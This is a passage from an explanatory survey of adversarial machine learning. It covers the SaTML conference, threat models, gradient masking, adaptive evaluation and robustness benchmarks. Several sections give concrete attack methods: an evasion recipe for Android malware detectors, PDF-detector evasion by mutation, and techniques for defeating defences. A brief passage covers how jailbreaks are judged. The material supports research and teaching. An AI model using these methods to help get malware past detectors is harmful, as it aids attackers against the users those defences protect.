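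He wrote that the new conference should help develop a "unified, coherent scientific community". The first meeting took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, from 8 to 10 February 2023. IEEE's call for papers covered attacks, defences, verification and privacy, but also fairness, accountability and interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs).

Authors can submit three kinds of paper to SaTML. A research paper presents new work in up to 12 pages, excluding references and appendices. A systematization of knowledge (SoK) paper has the same limit and either organises an established area or tests its long-held beliefs against the evidence. A position paper argues for a view and can be as short as five pages. The IEEE Symposium on Security & Privacy also uses the SoK format, and SaTML's terms for accepted papers match that conference's almost word for word.

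Other practices came from machine learning. The organisers took the first year's submissions through OpenReview, which ICLR and NeurIPS use, but by the third meeting they had moved to HotCRP, which is common in security. They adapted NeurIPS's rule on writing papers with language models. They also run a competition track in which, according to SaTML's *Competitions*, entrants compete for the highest score on tasks and datasets that the competition organisers supply. This resembles machine learning's benchmark culture, though some tasks concern security.

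In the first year, reviewers and authors exchanged anonymous messages before a decision. By the 2025 meeting the process had more stages:

1. Two reviewers read each paper. If the chairs then see no path to acceptance, they reject it early and save other reviewers the work.
2. The remaining authors discuss their papers with the reviewers, again anonymously, and can revise the text itself in response.
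3. The committee accepts the paper, rejects it, or asks for a major revision. The same reviewers judge the revised version.

IEEE SaTML took 11 weeks to review papers for its 2026 meeting. Authors submitted by 24 September 2025 and heard about early rejections on 29 October. A two-week discussion began on 19 November, and decisions followed on 10 December. NeurIPS usually announces its decisions in September, so authors it rejects can submit to SaTML almost at once. Authors whose papers another conference has rejected must attach the most recent reviews and explain how they responded.

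The conference is small. The contents of the first proceedings, from IEEE (2023), list 40 papers in nine sessions:

| Session at SaTML 2023 | Papers |
|---|---|
| Integrity at inference (mostly evasion and robustness) | 9 |
| Privacy | 5 |
| Verification in machine learning | 5 |
| Fairness | 4 |
| Distributed and collaborative learning | 4 |
| Interpretability and explainability | 4 |
| Model governance | 4 |
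| Integrity at training time (poisoning and backdoors) | 3 |
| Responsible AI | 2 |

Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, counted 34 papers at the second SaTML meeting, in Toronto. The proceedings of the third, in Copenhagen, fill 1,026 pages in two volumes (IEEE, 2025). At the 2023 average of just under 18 pages per paper, that would be about 58 papers, or fewer if the appendices were longer. The fourth meeting was in Munich from 23 to 25 March 2026. Its programme chairs were Konrad Rieck, who leads the machine learning and security group at the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026).

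### A merger or a third community

SaTML has so far done more to create a third group than to merge the existing two. Many of the same people return in different roles. Cummings was an author at the first meeting and a programme chair at the fourth. Thorsten Eisenhofer and Fabio Pierazzi were also authors in 2023. Eisenhofer joined the 2026 committee, and Pierazzi chaired a session in Munich. Jha had a paper in the first year and gave a keynote in the second. Papernot told Wyllie that the community he and others had put together at workshops and conferences "now has its own home".

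The leadership leans towards security and privacy. McDaniel, Rieck and Carmela Troncoso, who co-chaired the 2024 meeting with Papernot, are all best known for their work in that area, and Cummings works on differential privacy. The keynote speakers in Munich balanced this somewhat. Only Cavallaro came from systems security, while Moritz Hardt and Ashia Wilson are machine learning researchers and Monika Henzinger works on algorithms. The ordinary reviewers could be a different mix.

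The topics suggest a group of allied fields as much as a single one. Sessions on inference-time integrity, training-time integrity and verification had 17 of the 40 papers in 2023, while those on fairness, interpretability and responsible AI had 10. Attendees could leave with different ideas of the conference's purpose. In Arthur's *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023), researchers from an AI company who had presented a paper on human values described a conference on fairness and explainability that also welcomed adversarial work. Wyllie, a student of Papernot's, called the next meeting a home for machine learning security research. Her description fits the first programme better, but neither description covers all of it.

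Some papers combine the two traditions. SaTML's *Program* for 2026 includes an attack on graph neural networks that detect fraud on the Ethereum blockchain. A fraudster cannot directly edit the features such a model uses, because software computes them from real transactions. So the researchers, from the University of Luxembourg, used gradients to find promising directions and then searched, without gradients, for valid transactions that would move the features that way. Against one type of network, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time with only two or three transactions. Using gradients this way is standard in machine learning, while the requirement that someone could really make the transactions comes from security. But among the first 15 papers on the programme, only one other, on reducing the data needed for adversarial training, was mainly about adversarial examples. Many of the rest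 concerned privacy, fairness or language models.

SaTML is also too small to have published much of the field's research. Its 40 papers in 2023 equal five days of additions to the Waseda list, which grows by eight papers a day.

The established security conferences have meanwhile taken in far more work on machine learning. At NDSS in 2025, which accepted 16.1% of submissions overall, the security of machine learning and language models was the most common topic among both accepted and rejected papers, according to the NDSS Symposium's *NDSS 2025 FullStatistics* (2025). Security researchers now encounter machine learning at their own conferences, whether or not they attend SaTML. The category is broader than adversarial robustness, so the figures do not show how many of these papers concern adversarial examples.

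## What each community expects of a threat model

A security reviewer of a paper on evasion usually wants to know who would carry out the attack, what they would gain, and how much money and effort it would take. A machine learning reviewer is more likely to look for an exact limit on how far the attacker may change an input, because results without one are hard to compare. As security conferences accept more work on machine learning, more papers have to satisfy both kinds of reviewer.

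### Starting from an attacker

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, presented at a school for security researchers in Italy, Evans (2019) built a threat model from the attacker's goals and capabilities. The attacker's goal might be to run malicious software without detection or to commit cheque fraud. Her capabilities are the information she has, the actions she can take and the resources she can use. A limit on pixel changes describes only some of her actions and leaves out her goals and resources.

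Resources matter because no real system is perfectly secure. *A Marauder's Map* (2018), a talk on the security and privacy of machine learning, borrows this point from the computer scientist Butler Lampson. Burglars can break into houses and criminals can forge credit cards, so in practice security means making attacks hard enough to justify the cost of protection.

Security researchers also assume that the attacker knows how the system works. They call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after a nineteenth-century cryptographer. They make this assumption because designs leak, and replacing a whole design is much harder than replacing a leaked key. For example, the makers of a malware detector might hide its score and report only "malicious" or "benign", hoping that an attacker won't be able to tell whether a change has helped. Evans reported that attackers had found a way to evade PDF detectors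 using only the label.

The principle is a rule for designers and does not imply that every attacker has the design. Much of the later argument about realistic threat models depends on this distinction.

### Starting from a distance

Machine learning researchers more often start from a set of test images and a limit on how much an attacker may change them. For small colour photographs, a common limit is 8/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. She usually knows the model's parameters and succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and researchers don't specify why she wants one.

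This lets two groups that have never met test their defences on the same images at the same limit and compare the results. A shared limit is not quite enough, because the results also depend on how much effort goes into the attack. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) complained in *AttackBench* that each new attack seems to beat its predecessors because its inventors choose their own settings and let it query the model a different number of times. They built a common test for attacks to remove these differences. Biggio and Roli were on the team, so some security researchers want a standard measure too.

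A small survey hints that the two outlooks may begin with training. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found a statistically significant link between concern about attacks on models and a background in security, but no significant link with a background in machine learning. With so few people, the contrast could easily be chance. The p-values for work experience differed little, at 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning.

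### Two definitions of an adversarial example

In his 2018 keynote, Evans argued that researchers were using two definitions of an adversarial example. Both start from an original input $x$ and a label $t$ that the attacker wants. Under what he called the oracle definition, $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x')=t\quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal B(x')=\mathcal B(x),$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\mathcal B$ is the behaviour that matters. The oracle is whatever can tell whether the behaviour has survived, such as the vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader in his group's PDF experiments. The new file may otherwise differ from the old one in any way at all. His oldest example was the Trojan horse, which the Trojans classified as a gift although it held an army.

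The definition leads directly to an attack. Evans's group gave each mutated PDF a fitness of 0.5 minus the detector's score, or minus infinity if the file no longer did harm, and kept mutating the fittest. One insertion was enough for 162 of 500 malicious files. Others needed long sequences of changes, but after 614 rounds the group had got a version of every file past one detector, according to Evans's 2017 slides.

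The other definition replaces the behaviour with a distance:

$$f(x')=t\quad\text{and}\quad \Delta(x,x')\le\epsilon.$$

Here $\Delta$ is a simple measure, such as one of the norms. The definition assumes that a small change never alters what the input really is. Evans named it after Biggio, which is a little unfair, because the attacker in the 2013 paper also had to keep the PDF from breaking.

Evans had three objections to the distance definition:

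- Every model with boundaries has adversarial examples. Wherever a model switches from one label to another, some inputs lie just on either side, so even a perfect classifier would have a few.
- The limit on the attacker's strength is unnatural. A spammer does not care how many words she changes if people still read the advertisement.
- It values all adversarial examples equally, although some are much more useful to an attacker than others, or much cheaper to find.

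The first objection is weaker against robust accuracy, which measures how many test inputs lie that close to a boundary, not just whether any do. The second is harder to answer, even for images. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found that rotating and shifting a picture is enough to fool a classifier, a result included in lecture slides from MIT. A slight rotation changes a large share of the pixels, many by far more than 8/255, but a person would still recognize the object.

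Evans then sorted the papers at the workshop where he was speaking. Six used the distance definition and three used the oracle definition. Of the other twelve, five were not yet online and seven were about software or building classifiers. Nine papers are a small sample, but most of them used machine learning's definition even though the workshop was attached to a leading security conference.

Evans also thought that the definition shaped the defences. If an attacker can make only small changes, the obvious defence is to undo small changes, as his own feature squeezing does by simplifying the image. He conjectured that a simplification of this kind exists for every distance-limited attack, but by 2018 he was calling the conjecture "vacuous" because a defender could satisfy it by choosing a new simplification after each new attack. He preferred to design defences around what an attacker wants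 and can do, which he called the second oldest principle in security.

### How often an attack may succeed

Evans ended the keynote by comparing standards in three fields. Carlini (2019) repeated the comparison in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* and added the success rate at which a system would count as broken in each field.

| Field | Attack success (Evans, 2018) | Broken at (Carlini, 2019) | Threat models (Evans) | Proofs (Evans) |
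|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ | Information-theoretic or resource-bounded | Required |
| System security | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ | Capabilities, motivations, rationality | Common |
| Adversarial machine learning | $2^{0}$ or $2^{-1}$ | $2^{0}$ | White-box, black-box | "making progress?" |

A success rate of $2^{-128}$ is the chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first try, and $2^{-32}$ is about one in 4.3 billion. A rate of $2^{-1}$ means half of all attacks succeed, and $2^0$ means they all do. In Carlini's account, cryptographers would abandon a cipher if an attacker doubled their tiny chance of success, while machine learning researchers would give up on a defence only when it never worked. He compared the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s.

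The comparison is less precise than the exact powers of two make it look. Evans put an asterisk beside $2^{-1}$, presumably to mark a qualification. Eight months earlier, Evans had shown a version that gave the success rate of random guessing, with $2^{-11}$ and $2^{-6}$ for machine learning and the same figures for the other fields. The rows also measure different things. The figure for cryptography is the chance that a single guess is right, whereas the one for machine learning is the share of inputs on which a full attack works. Even so, the gap between the standards is enormous.

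Robust accuracy can look reassuring until we ask what an attacker needs. Suppose that a defence has 70% robust accuracy. An attack then has a 30% chance of success on a given input, or about $2^{-1.7}$. If the attacker has ten inputs to choose from and any one of them will do, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx0.97.$$

To keep that chance below 1%, the defence would need a robust accuracy of about 99.9%.

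This calculation assumes that the ten inputs come from the same source as the test set and that their successes are independent. If the inputs are near-copies of one image, they will probably all succeed or all fail, so her chance stays close to 30%. It also stays at 30% if she needs one particular input to work. If she can pick inputs that the model handles badly, her chance with ten is above 97%. A white-box attacker can try them all on her own copy of the model and send only one that works, so her failed attempts do her little harm.

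Some inputs are much easier to attack than others. Evans reported a black-box attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, that needed an average of 60,378 queries per image, but only 15,795 for the 20 easiest images. The relative difference was larger when the attack could use gradients, with an average of 82 steps over all the images and 3.6 over the easiest 20. An attacker does not know beforehand which images are easy, but a simple rule for choosing which ones to query found 20 adversarial examples with 1.3 times the minimum number of queries, compared with 3.9 times for choosing at random. An average over a whole test set therefore overstates the work required of an attacker who needs only a few successes.

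### Changes that no real file can match

The discussion so far assumes that the attacker can produce the altered input. She can do this with a digital image, because the features are the pixels. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why she may not be able to do it with software.

Let $\varphi$ be the function that turns a real object $z$, such as an Android app, into a list of features $x$. A standard attack searches for a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier accept $x+\delta$ as harmless. But the attacker needs a working app whose features are $x+\delta$. Such an app may not exist, and even if it does, there is usually no procedure for constructing it from the features.

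Suppose that the detector checks whether an app contains a certain component, and that harmless apps often do. To add the component, the attacker has to add code that uses it, and that code needs parameters and other components, which switch on further features. If $T$ is her modification of the app and $\delta^*$ is the change she was aiming for, she ends up with

$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta^*+\eta.$$

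The extra term $\eta$ contains the side effects. They follow no gradient, so they can make the app look more harmless or more malicious, and she generally cannot calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues proposed that anyone designing such an attack should state four constraints: the changes the attacker can make, the behaviour she must preserve, how the result must look plausible to a person, and the automatic clean-up it must survive. The last constraint undermines some attacks in earlier papers. One only added entries to an app's list of permissions, and a defender could remove those by checking which permissions the app uses.

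They then built an attack that met all four constraints. It targeted DREBIN, a linear malware detector, and a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, they gave the attacker full knowledge of both. The attack has four steps:

1. Find the 500 features that count most strongly towards "harmless". For each, cut up to five working pieces of code out of harmless apps, and discard any piece whose side effects outweigh its benefit.
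2. For a given malicious app, rank the pieces by how much they would lower its score, side effects included.
3. Choose pieces in that order until the predicted score is low enough, skipping any that would add more than one permission or a permission that Android's documentation lists as dangerous.
4. Insert them all behind a condition that is always false, but in a form that a program analysing the code would struggle to recognise. The new code never runs, so the malware behaves as before.

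The experiments used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Excluding apps on which the code-transplanting software crashed, the attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app that the detectors had originally caught, usually within minutes. The only test of whether these versions still worked was to install and start them on an emulator.

McDaniel's centre had found that many adversarial examples for network traffic were impossible, so a model can look weaker than it is. But the Android result shows that realistic constraints won't necessarily protect a model. Designing the attack took much more work under those constraints, but once Pierazzi and colleagues had automated it, they could produce thousands of adversarial apps. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, likewise argues that gradients remain useful for attacking models with hand-built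 features, if the attacker can make the changes in a real file.

### From the model to the system

At a Schloss Dagstuhl seminar in July 2022, several participants from industry remarked that real attackers guess. Pierazzi and five others, including Apruzzese and Anderson, took up the remark in a 2022 position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argued that researchers study models while attackers face systems in which a model is one component. The team, which included people from Meta and Norton, drew on three industry cases and a review of the literature.

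The first case was Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the last examines the content of a post, using the kind of deep learning model that researchers usually attack. A black-box attack that sends thousands of queries may never get past the first layer. When Facebook blocks a spammer, she cannot tell which layer caught her, and the response may be delayed or vary for identical posts.

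For the second case, a security company let the team look for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the company's image-based detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 inputs imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two team members looked through 4,600 screenshots to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks that didn't require gradients, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping the image (20).

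However, the sample contains only inputs that the detector was unsure about. An attacker who used gradients to push the score far past the threshold would have produced a confident wrong answer, and no analyst would have reviewed it. A change too faint to see would also be hard to find by looking at screenshots. Apruzzese and colleagues admitted that they could not be certain without asking the attackers. When they presented the paper at SaTML in 2023, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

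The third case was a contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Researchers often judge how demanding an attack is by counting its queries. The winners used 320, far fewer than the fourth team's 9,982. But Apruzzese and colleagues noted that the winners were two experts who finished on the last of 42 days, while one person took third place with 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners were waiting to see what others did, so the 42 days overstate how much they worked. Still, a query count leaves out expertise and labour, which may be the most expensive parts of an attack. It also leaves out computing time, which Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, want researchers to include when they compare black-box attacks.

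Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five experimented on a real system. Only three put a price on an attack, and none counted human effort. Because these papers appeared at security conferences, the narrow threat model can no longer be attributed to machine learning reviewers alone.

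Apruzzese and colleagues wanted threat models to cover the whole system and include human costs. They also asked companies to work more closely with academics, and researchers to release their code without fear of blame for mistakes. A paper in their review, by Xiao and colleagues, shows why the whole system matters. It describes images altered so that they showed something different after the system resized them. The model labelled the resized image correctly, but the label was wrong for the original image.

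Later papers differ on how much an attacker can do without a model's gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tried attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than in earlier papers, which reported success rates of over 95%. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could make random changes, keep the best one and repeat, which is much the same search with less guidance. This search needs some feedback, which Facebook's spammers barely get, but Evans's PDF experiments show that it can work well when feedback is available.

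Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, looked at the decision from a company's side. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assumed that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as any other input. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

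$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p=\bigl[c_n(1-p)+c_a p\bigr](1-A+z),$$

which gives

$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_a\,p+c_n(1-p)}.$$

If the two kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to $z=pA$. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues concluded that most companies should not build robust models, especially since training one can cost a hundred times as much or more. They preferred to change the system around the model, for example by using cryptographic signatures to protect training data against poisoning.

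They recognised that the conclusion depends on the costs. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss in the same example rises to 48 points. A bank deciding on loans could be in that position, because a fraudster may move the money out of reach, while an honest borrower who received a loan by mistake will often repay it.

A company deciding what to fix this year is right to begin with the blurred logos that phishers already use. But that is a weak reason to stop studying stronger attacks, because spammers changed methods whenever filters began to block the old ones, and phishers may do the same.

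### What a simple limit can still test

The usual reply to all these criticisms is that a simple limit is a necessary first test, because a defence that fails against tiny changes can hardly withstand an attacker who is free to make larger ones. Pierazzi and colleagues proved a theorem that offers some support. A real object can fool the classifier only if some change to the features, within the constraints of the domain, also fools it. A defender who could show that no permitted change to the features fools the classifier would therefore have ruled out every real attack.

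The test's value depends on which changes it permits. An attacker can make any change to a digital image within 8/255, so a model that fails the test has a real weakness. Passing doesn't show that the model can withstand rotations, which lie outside the limit. In malware detection, even a failure may not reveal a real weakness, because the feature changes that fooled the model may not correspond to any working program. The test is therefore necessary in some domains but only convenient in others. Raff and colleagues suggest keeping such "lab" threat models for learning what models can do, and developing separate benchmarks for practical use.

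The limit is much less useful for language models. Its main purpose was to guarantee that the correct label had not changed, and no simple measure of distance can guarantee that for text. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning, even though a complete rewrite can preserve it. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack on text classifiers that swapped similar-looking characters or words with similar meanings. The attack limited the number of edits, but checking that the results were plausible still required a study with human readers.

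A jailbreak often has no original text to stay close to. The attacker can write anything up to the length the model accepts, and she succeeds if the model gives an answer the developer wanted it to withhold. This is closer to Evans's oracle definition, because success depends on the model's behaviour and not on distance from an original input. But a human or automated judge has to decide whether the answer really gives the attacker what she wanted, and can get this wrong. This brings back the labelling problem that norm limits were meant to avoid.

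Researchers can still set other limits, such as how many words an attacker may add to a request, how many attempts she gets or how much computing time she may use. These keep results comparable, but they restrict only her effort and don't ensure that the altered request keeps its meaning. A failure within tight limits is real, because an actual attacker could cause it too. But a model that withstands every attack within those limits may still fail when an attacker rewrites the whole request.

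## How a defence is tested

Researchers test a defence by finding out how much damage an attacker can do within the limits of the threat model. In security, Kerckhoffs' principle means they should attack it with full knowledge of how it works. This expectation spread to machine learning between about 2017 and 2020, mainly because a few people kept breaking published defences.

### Why old attacks prove little

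A high robust accuracy can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attacks were weak. Running more attacks is of limited help in telling which, because most attacks on images follow the gradient, and a defence that spoils the gradient stops several of them as easily as one.

Defensive distillation did this by accident. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method for training a small network to imitate a large one, and published the result at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The defence changes the softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which turns the score $z_i$ for each label into a probability:

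$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The constant $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. To distil a network defensively, its owner takes four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A picture of a 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
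4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Papernot and McDaniel's team expected the softer labels to produce a smoother model. In their tests, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the improvement to the gradients shrinking by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the tiny gradients hid the errors without removing them. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to produce much larger scores, which are no longer divided when the temperature is set back to 1. On average, the absolute values of a network's scores added up to 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it.

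If an ordinary network's two highest scores for an image are 5 apart, the softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about 0.7%. If distillation widens the gap to 500, the probability drops to about $10^{-217}$, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attacker cannot use it to choose how to change the image. But multiplying every score by 100 does not change the label, which depends only on which score is highest.

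Dividing the scores by $T$ again was enough to make the L-BFGS attack from 2013 work. Carlini and Wagner also designed three new attacks, for the $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms, and all three produced the target label on every image. This 100% success rate is less informative than it seems, because they counted a success however large the change to the image was. The comparison with ordinary networks is more informative, since distillation made the attacks at most slightly less effective. They could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after they had divided the scores.

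In a second paper from 2017, the pair tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and found that an attacker who takes the detector into account can get past them too. The attack on Evans's feature squeezing also took the defence into account.

Not everyone accepted these results at once. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reported only that the attacks "are claimed to be successful" against defensive distillation, though it also called the defence an example of gradient masking.

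### Gradient masking in nine defences

Gradient masking is when a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the model's errors. The PDF detectors of 2013 had the same problem, although nobody had intended it as a defence. Their flat scores stalled the first attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine papers at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. The masking took three forms, and each needed a different remedy.

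Some defences include a step with no usable slope. Suppose that a preprocessor $g$ rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier $f$ sees the image. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. However, the rounded image is still close to the original. The attacker can therefore run the image through the real defence but pretend, when she computes the gradient, that $g$ does nothing:

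$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

Athalye and colleagues named this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If $g$ changes the image more, the attacker can replace it with any similar smooth function, but should do so only when computing the gradient. When the team left $g$ out altogether, its attack failed against one defence and became much weaker against another.

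Other defences make random changes, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient from one random draw tells the attacker how to fool that draw, and the next may be different. She can instead average over many draws $t$, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E_t\, f(t(x))=\mathbb E_t\,\nabla f(t(x)).$$

A few defences put the image through a long loop, for example to move it step by step towards something that looks like the training data. The loop acts like an extremely deep network, so the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back through it. The attacker can avoid this by searching only among images that the loop, $g$, leaves unchanged. To do this, the attacker writes the image as $h(z)$, where $h$ is a smooth function with $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels.

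With these techniques, the team reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. Its principle failed completely, but imperfections in the actual system hindered the attack. These figures are for each defence alone, although some papers had combined theirs with other training methods. The study covered every paper of its kind at the conference, so the team could not have picked only easy targets.

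The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made against itself. In the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\text{loss}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause on an image $x$ with label $y$, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Under attack, the model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, roughly 8/255. This was far below the accuracy that the broken defences had appeared to offer, but the result did not contradict any claim by Madry's team.

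### The steps of an adaptive evaluation

An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs against a particular defence, knowing how it works. In 2019 nine researchers, including both Papernot and Carlini, published guidelines for such tests under the title *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Together with the techniques from the ICLR study, they lead to roughly the following procedure for an image classifier:

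1. Fix the limit on changes, and give the attacker everything except the random numbers that the defence will draw.
2. Look through the defence for any step that could spoil the gradient, and find a way around it.
3. Run an attack that takes many small steps, and continue until more steps stop helping. Athalye's team used between 100 and 10,000.
4. Try attacks that need no gradient, such as random noise of the permitted size, or a search that sees only the model's labels.
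5. Remove the parts of the defence one at a time to see which of them does the work.
6. Run the altered images through the complete, unmodified defence. Count an image as robust only if every attack on it has failed.

The usual attack for the third step is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method with a small step size $\alpha$:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\bigl(x_k+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x_k,y)\bigr).$$

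If a step leaves the permitted region, $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the image back to its edge.

Some results show that an attack is not working properly. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, and an attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. Success should also rise with the size of the permitted change and eventually reach 100%. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may move each by 0.5, she can turn any image into the same plain grey. A classifier choosing between ten equally common labels cannot then be right more than 10% of the time.

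Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs may not reveal every case of masking. Even if a defence passes all the checks, a better attack may still break it, and only a proof (certified robustness) can rule that out. The attacker has the easier task, because they need only one method that works.

### Thirteen more defences

A year after the guidelines, Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Madry checked whether testing had improved. They chose thirteen defences from the previous two years that looked interesting, spent two months on them and broke them all. In a post about the work, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably" yes.

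Earlier papers had often shown only that existing attacks failed, but ten of these thirteen papers included an adaptive attack. Those attacks were too weak, however, and many of the defences had the old flaw of making the gradient hard to follow. Carlini was most worried that papers argued at length that they had avoided this problem when they had not.

He attributed the failures partly to the difficulty of the task, especially for people trained in machine learning, and partly to a shortage of reviewers who could check it. Each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, so some were bound to reach reviewers who had never attacked a defence.

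The result shows that a paper could include an adaptive attack and still report a badly inflated figure. A reader therefore has to judge how good the attack was, which is harder than checking whether there was one. The thirteen defences were ones that caught the team's attention, not a random sample, and the result doesn't imply that every defence of the period was worthless.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

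Adaptive evaluation also makes defences hard to compare, because one team may attack its own defence harder than another does. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions. One of these functions gives the same value when all the scores are scaled up together, so inflated scores like those of a distilled network do not disable it. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square, tries random square patches and keeps the ones that help, without using gradients.

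RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on models from published papers. Models must have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. These three rules closely match the three kinds of masking in the ICLR study, and they keep out defences that a fixed test would probably overrate. The organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks and list the lowest known robust accuracy for each model.

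In April 2026, the highest accuracy under attack that RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%. A very large network from 2024, trained on 300 million synthetic images, achieved this and classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Madry's 2018 model scored 44.04% under attack, about three points less than in the ICLR study, so its accuracy did not collapse under a stronger test as that of the masked defences had.

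Defences have therefore improved on this benchmark, but progress has slowed or moved elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models for this setting on the leaderboard, none published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the same network first in June. For CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 labels, the best known figure was only 42.66%.

A fixed test can also mislead. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, adds an operation to a finished network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. AutoAttack showed an improvement for three leading models. Attacks that used BPDA to get around the added operation then brought each of them below the model it had started from:

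| Original model | Robust accuracy before | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, under attacks using BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, fourth-best model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, best model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The attacks on the original models were not identical, so the small losses may not be real. But the gains of one or two points, which would have been enough for a new record, clearly depended on the choice of attack.

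Researchers do not always run the fixed test in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out one of the four attacks because it was much less effective than the others. Its robust accuracies were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

### Broken defences at a security conference

The publication record does not support the view that security researchers taught machine learning researchers how to test defences. Defensive distillation came from a security group and passed review at a leading security conference, although its inventors had tested it with an existing attack. The study of the nine ICLR defences appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference. Adversarial training, the defence that held up best in that study, also came from machine learning researchers.

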